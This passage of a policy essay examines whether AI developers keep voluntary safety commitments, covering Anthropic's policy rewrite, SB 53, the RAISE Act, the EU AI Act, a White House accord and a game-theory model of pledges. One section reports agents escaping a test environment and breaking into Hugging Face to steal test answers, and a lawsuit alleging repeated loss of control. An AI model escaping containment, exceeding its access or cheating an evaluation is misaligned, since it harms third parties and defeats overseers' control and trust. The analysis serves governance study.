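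Habryka and thezvi both argue that Anthropic should still face consequences for breaking its word, even if breaking it was the right decision. If a company gets full credit for honesty whenever it drops a promise, it has little reason to think hard before making the next one.

Anthropic's best defence probably came from Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, who said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026. This is the kind of exit Helfer considers forgivable, a response to changed circumstances. The defence is only partly convincing, because competition between developers was predictable in 2023, even if few people could have predicted how far Washington would turn against AI regulation.

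#### What Anthropic lost

The clearest loss is trust among people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and says the change made future cooperation harder among developers and between developers and governments. Schmidt's findings about treaties fit this pattern, since people who had relied on the promise reacted much more strongly than people who had never heard of it.

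There is little sign that rewriting the RSP hurt Anthropic commercially. Seven months later, the company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The rewrite may still have driven some customers away. But Anthropic was also in a public confrontation with the US Department of War around the same time, and its stand won praise even from thezvi. Customers gained for other reasons would make any losses over the RSP hard to detect.

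Nobody seems to have counted how many employees left, or how many candidates turned down jobs, because of the change. Some staff defended it in public, but that is weak evidence of what the rest thought, because employees who disagree with their company have good reason to keep quiet.

The effect on Anthropic's policy influence is also unclear. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, since many had modelled them on Anthropic's. But OpenAI and Google had already made parts of theirs depend on what rivals did in 2025. In September 2026, the heads of three rival companies quickly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so rivals evidently still listen to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether they would trust it to keep a joint agreement.

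Anthropic may be able to win back some trust. In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at significant cost to itself. The pause in general releases that began on 30 November could meet that condition, but it is less than a week old.

### What notice or a stated reason would add

A notice period would have made a practical difference in February 2026. Under the old RSP, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP removed both the threshold and the requirement.

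Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports now cover much of the same material, so the public lost little information. But Anthropic no longer had a duty to show that the risk was acceptable. A six-month notice period would have kept that duty in force until 24 August and applied it to any model that crossed the threshold before then.

Canada's exit shows that a fixed period is weak because a party can see the deadline coming and give notice in time. The Energy Charter Treaty's rule for investments would be harder to avoid. A developer could similarly promise to keep applying its old rules to every model whose training began before it announced a change. It could still weaken its policy at any time, but only for models it had not yet started training.

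Requiring a company to state its reasons would add less. The United States had to name the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and it named them and left. Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite at length, though no rule required it to. Reasons are more useful if the company publishes them before the change takes effect, while staff, the board and outsiders can still argue with them.

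Giving reasons for abandoning a promise can also help to restore it. Anthropic blamed its retreat partly on politics and on its rivals' unwillingness to hold back. If it had also said what would have to change for it to restore its promise to pause, then when its rivals called for a slower pace in September, people could have asked whether those conditions had been met.

Any of these rules would probably make developers promise less at the start, just as strict exit rules discourage countries from joining treaties. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a promise to pause, because a company that can delete the promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient will keep it only when it would have paused anyway.

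## What law and penalties add to a voluntary pledge

A law can make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises while still letting the company decide what to promise. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted versions of this approach for frontier AI. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the law requires it to publish and follow that framework. A developer that silently breaks its framework also breaks the law, but it can usually still weaken the text.

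### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards.

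A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. By default, it sends the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain the internal-use summaries or incident reports. The office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027.

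The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects safety staff who report violations.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single fine would rarely cost as much as delaying a major model.

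A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. Anthropic's RSP doesn't allow that delay, though it also doesn't require the company to give reasons for a change.

SB 53 penalises a company for silently breaking a promise, but not for weakening it by revision or dropping it openly. In those two cases the public at least finds out about the change, which often didn't happen with corporate climate targets for 2020.

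### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways, such as giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

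The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

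A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework, but the code requires that framework to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer may later weaken the framework if it records its reasons and sends the new version to the EU's AI Office. Unlike California, the EU can then object that the new version no longer meets the law.

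| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^26 calculations | Generally more than 10^25 calculations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
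| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but not below what the Act requires |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Of the three, only the European fine seems large enough to affect whether a developer delays a model. But the European Commission has been able to impose such fines only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

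### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation of violating California's AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", and the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer.

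OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive test for such independence. If a company can interpret ambiguous wording in its own favour on the day it releases a model, its duty to follow its framework is much weaker than it looks.

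*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September. OpenAI had published a new framework with three risk tiers in May, but it didn't assign any tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't assess loss of control.

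This accusation is plausible but open to dispute. SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, and the cards contained no section on loss of control. But in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied with the law. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

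#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with their usual safety filters off. Agents running on the models escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

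A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Investigators may need a detailed report to find out whether that happened, but the company has to file one only if it did. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

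The public learned the details because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish them. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

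California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company told the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

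A court has yet to rule on these allegations. But the suit shows how a company's public assurances can become legally enforceable without a special AI law. If a company tells customers that it follows a safety practice and it doesn't, a state can sue it for misleading them. The penalties could also be larger than under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state is also asking for a court order against unsafe testing, which could affect OpenAI more than a fine.

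Other states have taken a similar approach. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe.

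One drawback is that these laws punish misleading assurances, so a company can reduce its legal risk by giving fewer of them. Public nuisance law instead concerns the danger a company creates, whatever it promised.

### Does legal force make companies promise less?

A company that must obey everything in its framework has a reason to put less in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal compliance document from the one that describes their wider safety policy.

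OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law. In February, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following the Preparedness Framework. After May, OpenAI could argue that only the newer document bound it. OpenAI may have separated the two documents for reasons unrelated to the accusation, since it also needed a document for the EU.

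The compliance document leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input, and most of its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". OpenAI does promise to hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable.

The law led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation in its compliance document, because the EU code lists that risk. OpenAI had stopped tracking the similar risk of persuasion. But the new commitment is thin. OpenAI says it is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

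Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its RSP as a separate voluntary policy. Two months later it removed the RSP's promise to pause. SB 53 probably didn't apply to that change, because the promise was in the voluntary policy. Even if it had, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic published both anyway.

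So far, legal force seems to have led companies to leave their boldest promises out of the legally binding document, rather than drop them. The evidence comes from two companies, and nobody knows what either would have promised without the laws. SB 53's fines do little to explain the companies' caution. If an ambitious promise carried a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, its expected cost would be only $100,000. Companies probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity.

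A developer can also gain from a law that binds its rivals. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53 while the legislature was considering it, although several technology trade groups opposed it. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill in Congress, which has not passed. A federal law could weaken the present rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

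### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is purely voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems.
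- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says governments may eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements and specifies no penalty. President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

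The White House added deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but that will reveal little about how much the auditor can see. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, which may keep the findings private. It is also unclear what will happen if an auditor finds a serious failure and the board does nothing. The Straits Times reported in September that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If it had real powers, it could act when a company's board does not.

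Signing a pledge carries some legal risk. If a company told customers it had the promised controls when it didn't, a state could bring the kind of case that California has brought against OpenAI.

### Export controls in June 2026

The US government has already acted much more forcefully outside any pledge. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

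The government kept a risky model off the market for nineteen days, something the strongest safety frameworks only promise to do. It did so without needing a trial or a breach of the company's own rules. Losing the use of its best models for that long could easily cost a developer more than SB 53's maximum fine.

But this kind of pressure does little to make companies keep their pledges. A penalty encourages compliance if a company can tell in advance what will trigger it and can avoid it by keeping its word. If the government can withdraw a model whether or not the developer has followed its own safety framework, the developer learns to satisfy officials instead. According to The Information, the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't judge whether it treats companies consistently.

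### A model of pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to examine when a pledge with penalties works better than a rule for everyone. Two developers race to finish a powerful AI system. At each step, a developer can work safely, which is slower and costs money, or take risks. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that takes risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

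The calculation below uses one set of values from the paper. The prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 steps to finish, and a risk-taker works 1.5 times as fast. Each step brings in 4 units of market income for the two to share in proportion to their speed, and working safely costs 1 unit a step. With a 60% chance of disaster, a developer's average result per step is:

| | The other works safely | The other takes risks |
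|---|---|---|
| It works safely | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| It takes risks | 61.0 | 30.8 |

When both developers work safely, each gets half the prize (50 per step) and half the market income (2), minus the cost of safety (1). If only one takes risks, it wins the whole prize faster and earns 152.4 per step, but keeps this only 40% of the time. This is a collective action problem because each does better by taking risks whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both work safely.

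That is true only at some levels of risk. With a 10% chance of disaster, two risk-takers get about 69 each, more than the 51 they would each get by working safely. With these values, they are better off taking risks together if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, the danger is high enough that developers tend to work safely without any rules. Private and shared interests conflict between those two figures.

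Han and colleagues then let the developers make a binding agreement to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. There are five strategies:

- Sign, and work safely if the other signs too. Take risks if it doesn't.
- Do the same, but also punish a partner that signs and cheats.
- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign, and take risks openly.
- Refuse to sign, but work safely anyway.

Punishment slows down a developer that cheats, but it can also slow down the developer that imposes it, unless an outside institution does the punishing. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that tend to copy successful strategies, and calculated how common each strategy becomes.

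An unenforced promise fails in the 60% example because a developer that signs and cheats gets 61, while one that keeps its promise gets 51. A penalty has to remove that gain of 10, which is about a fifth of what an honest developer earns. If an inspector catches only half the violations, the penalty has to be twice as large. These proportions depend on the chosen numbers, but they show why a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter developers competing for billions of dollars.

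Refusing to sign also leaves a developer worse off in this example. Developers willing to sign take risks when they meet one that refuses, so both end up with 30.8 instead of 51. In the simulation, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats are the most common type in the lower part of the conflict zone. If punishing harms the punisher too much, cheats can survive.

Blanket regulation punishes every developer that takes risks, including those that never signed. Where the risk is low, this suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited both developers, whereas a voluntary agreement lets them openly refuse to commit. In many cases in the conflict zone, the agreement also produced more safe work than punishment alone. The case for voluntary commitments with sanctions is therefore strongest when a regulator can't tell how dangerous a technology is.

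However, the model leaves out harm to the public, which is the main concern about frontier AI. In the model, a disaster only means that the risk-taker loses its gains. In the 10% example, the two developers together gain about 37 units per step by taking risks. If the expected harm to everyone else were larger than that, society would be better off if both worked safely, and letting them refuse to sign would be a mistake. The case for a blanket rule is much stronger when a single failure could kill thousands of people who had no part in the race.

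The agreement also lasts for the whole race, whereas real developers can rewrite their frameworks partway through. Under SB 53, a developer could benefit from a promise for 90 steps of the race and then lawfully drop it for the last ten.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol solved a different problem from SB 53, because it penalised countries for staying out. Kyoto's Enforcement Branch could act only against members, and Canada escaped it by leaving. From 1990, Montreal's members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later banned exports to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

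This worked because each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by continuing to use the old chemicals and earns $300 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain them, spread evenly across the world market. If members make up 20% of that market, staying out costs the country $60 million a year in lost exports, so it stays out. At 50%, staying out costs $150 million, so it joins. The tipping point is one third, where the lost exports equal the savings.

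The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members also reduced leakage, because a manufacturer couldn't escape the rules by moving to a non-member and shipping its products back. Members could still trade with a non-member that showed it was following the rules. It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success came from trade limits rather than from funding and new substitutes.

A counterpart for AI would need something that members control and developers can't easily do without. Advanced chips, large data centres and access to rich markets are the obvious candidates. Members could refuse to sell chips or computing power to a developer that rejected the common safety rules, or keep its models out of their markets. Foreign developers must already follow the AI Act to offer their models in the EU. But a developer could accept losing one market, or use a dangerous model internally without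 selling it.

Members would also need a reliable way to tell who was following the rules. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but an AI model can cross a border as a file, and its users may never see how its developer trained or tested it. The rules would probably have to start with things inspectors can check, such as where large numbers of chips are and whether outside evaluators have had access to a model.

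The last requirement is enough members to pass the tipping point. If the United States and its allies withheld chips from developers that rejected the rules, those developers would have a strong reason to join, but only until another country could supply comparable chips. Members would also have to apply the same rules to their own companies. Otherwise, other governments would reasonably see the trade limits as protection for American developers, and would have more reason to build a rival chip supply than to join.
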